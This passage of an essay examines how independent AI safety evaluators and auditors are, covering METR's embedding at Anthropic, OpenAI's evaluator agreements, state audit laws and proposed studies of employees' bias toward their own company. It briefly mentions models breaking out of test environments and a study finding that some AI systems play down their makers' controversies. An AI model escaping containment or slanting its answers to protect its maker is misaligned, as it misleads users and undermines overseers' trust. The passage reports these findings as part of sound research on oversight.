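METR's position is better because it uses its own funding and says it takes none from AI companies or their executives. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

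METR has also criticized Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR judged that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR wrote this before its employees moved into Anthropic's offices, so the review doesn't show how they will judge the company after months of working beside its staff. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties could bias METR even if it refuses money.

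Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that the regulator chooses a bank's examiner, while Anthropic chose its evaluator, METR. A company could get favorable evaluators without corrupting anyone, by inviting people who already trust it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies have influenced science this way by supporting earnest researchers whose work already suited them.

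In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls them good choices but thinks their access falls well short of what Altman promised. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests of its models' behavior for six weeks. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

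The agreements also limit what evaluators can publish. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If these limits hold back unfavorable findings more often than favorable ones, each favorable report is weaker evidence, as with the silent doubters above.

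Six companies committed to outside assessment in the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the four layers of oversight it asks of each company: controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter qualifications, but readers can check her claim against the accord's text. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) adds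 that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and no uniform rules to rely on.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 2028, each large frontier developer must have an independent auditor assess every year whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer hires the auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but the auditor is still in much the same position as Moore and colleagues' flat-fee agents, who favored their side anyway. Because the audit is annual, the auditor also has a reason to want to be rehired.

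Regulators also cannot easily find out when an auditor has been lenient. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineers who repeated the auditors' readings could expose leniency within weeks.

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the text on CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026), the law sets up a public registry of auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars anyone not on it from auditing the controls that AI developers need to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess controls they helped design, or seek a job with the company during the audit. The law protects an auditor's employees if they report its misconduct, which could expose deliberate distortion but not an error that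 everyone on the team believes. It states that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a prohibited interest. The company under audit receives the report, and nothing in the law stops it from choosing its own auditor.

The registry could still make a stronger system possible. A state with a list of qualified auditors could assign one to each company at random, pay them from a fund to which every developer contributes, and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests without seeing the first one's results. Repeating tests would work well for questions such as how often a model breaks out of a test environment, but less well for whether a company's safeguards are adequate, where two honest auditors can disagree for good reasons. However, if auditors chosen by companies consistently gave higher ratings than those assigned by the state, that would reveal a bias even without a right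 answer.

### Two studies that researchers could run

Researchers could measure how lenient employees are toward their own company. Employees of several AI companies would read short reports of safety incidents and rate how serious each incident was and how well the company had responded. Each report would attribute the incident at random to the reader's employer, a rival or an unnamed company, and would otherwise be identical. Researchers would have to tell readers that the incidents were hypothetical, since employees would realize that an incident at their own company was invented.

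Suppose employees of companies A and B rate the seriousness of incidents from 0 to 10. A's employees average 5.0 for incidents labeled A and 6.0 for the same incidents labeled B, a gap of 1.0. B's employees average 5.2 for incidents labeled B and 5.8 for those labeled A, a gap of 0.6. If B has a worse reputation with everyone, that widens the first gap and narrows the second by the same amount. The average of the two gaps, 0.8 points, therefore measures leniency toward one's own company, and half the difference between them, 0.2 points, measures the effect of B's worse reputation.

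To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point difference in approval, with approval rates near 60 percent, the study would need about 590 answers for each version of the name. If each person judged several incidents, a few hundred employees might be enough. The researchers should avoid advertising the study as one about bias, as the consent form for the auditors did.

A private rating with an accuracy incentive would help show whether the leniency was sincere. Since there is no correct rating, the researchers could pay employees for predicting the average rating of outside experts who had seen no company names. They could announce the payment to half the participants before the reading and to the other half afterward. Any leniency remaining in the second half would be a measure of sincere bias. Less leniency in the first half would suggest that the payment had made them read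 more fairly.

The same study could also test the effect of money indirectly. Before reading, a randomly chosen third of the employees would answer questions about their shares, another third about their team, and the rest about neither. If only the questions about shares made people more lenient, money would be the more likely cause. Finding no difference would prove little, because employees whose shares make up most of their wealth probably don't need to be reminded of them.

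*Value Leakage* (2026) used similar methods on AI models, comparing their answers when a question named the company that made them with their answers when it didn't. Google's Gemini leaned against Google on one question, about whether AI is a financial bubble, partly because naming the company led it to consider Google's particular problems, such as losing advertising revenue to AI search. Naming their company might also lead employees to consider what they know about it. They may rate an incident there as less serious because they know about safeguards the incident report doesn't mention, which would not be bias. Asking them afterward what they had assumed about the company would help distinguish the effect of such knowledge from bias.

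Ratings of AI models by other models may need the same check. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down their makers' controversies more than other companies'. But when models from seven companies served as judges in the study, none significantly favored its own maker. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's use of its own models to rate how much research Claude leads, although rating another model's account of a controversy is a different task.

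A second study would pay employees to forecast safety incidents, because researchers could later check the forecasts against what happened. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Employees of several companies and informed outsiders could estimate the probability that each company would report one in the next six months. If Anthropic's staff gave Anthropic lower probabilities than OpenAI's staff and the outsiders did, the outcomes would help show whether Anthropic's staff knew more or were too hopeful.

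The researchers could pay each participant $100 × (1 − (p − x)²), where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the company reports an incident and 0 if it doesn't. Participants then maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they believe. An employee who thinks the probability is 30 percent can expect $79 on average if she says so and $75 if she says 10 percent. Since the forecast is private, she gains nothing by making her employer look good. A random half of the employees could first list ways their employer's safeguards might fail. That would test whether the exercise that reduced litigants' bias also works on people judging their own company.

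Employees might gain inside information from the forecasts, as in Google's markets, and Anthropic, like Google, is now a public company. The researchers would have to keep the forecasts sealed until after the deadline and exclude staff who decide what to report. A conscientious company may also report incidents that a careless one would miss or ignore, so its employees could look overoptimistic only because their employer is honest.

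Serious incidents may also be too rare to test employees' forecasts quickly. Suppose employees forecast a 10 percent chance of an incident in each of 20 independent cases, and the true chance is 20 percent. They would expect two incidents when they should expect four. But two or fewer would occur about one time in five, and the employees would then seem to have been right. Having them forecast minor incidents as well would give a faster answer, though people who judge small failures accurately may still be too hopeful about large ones.
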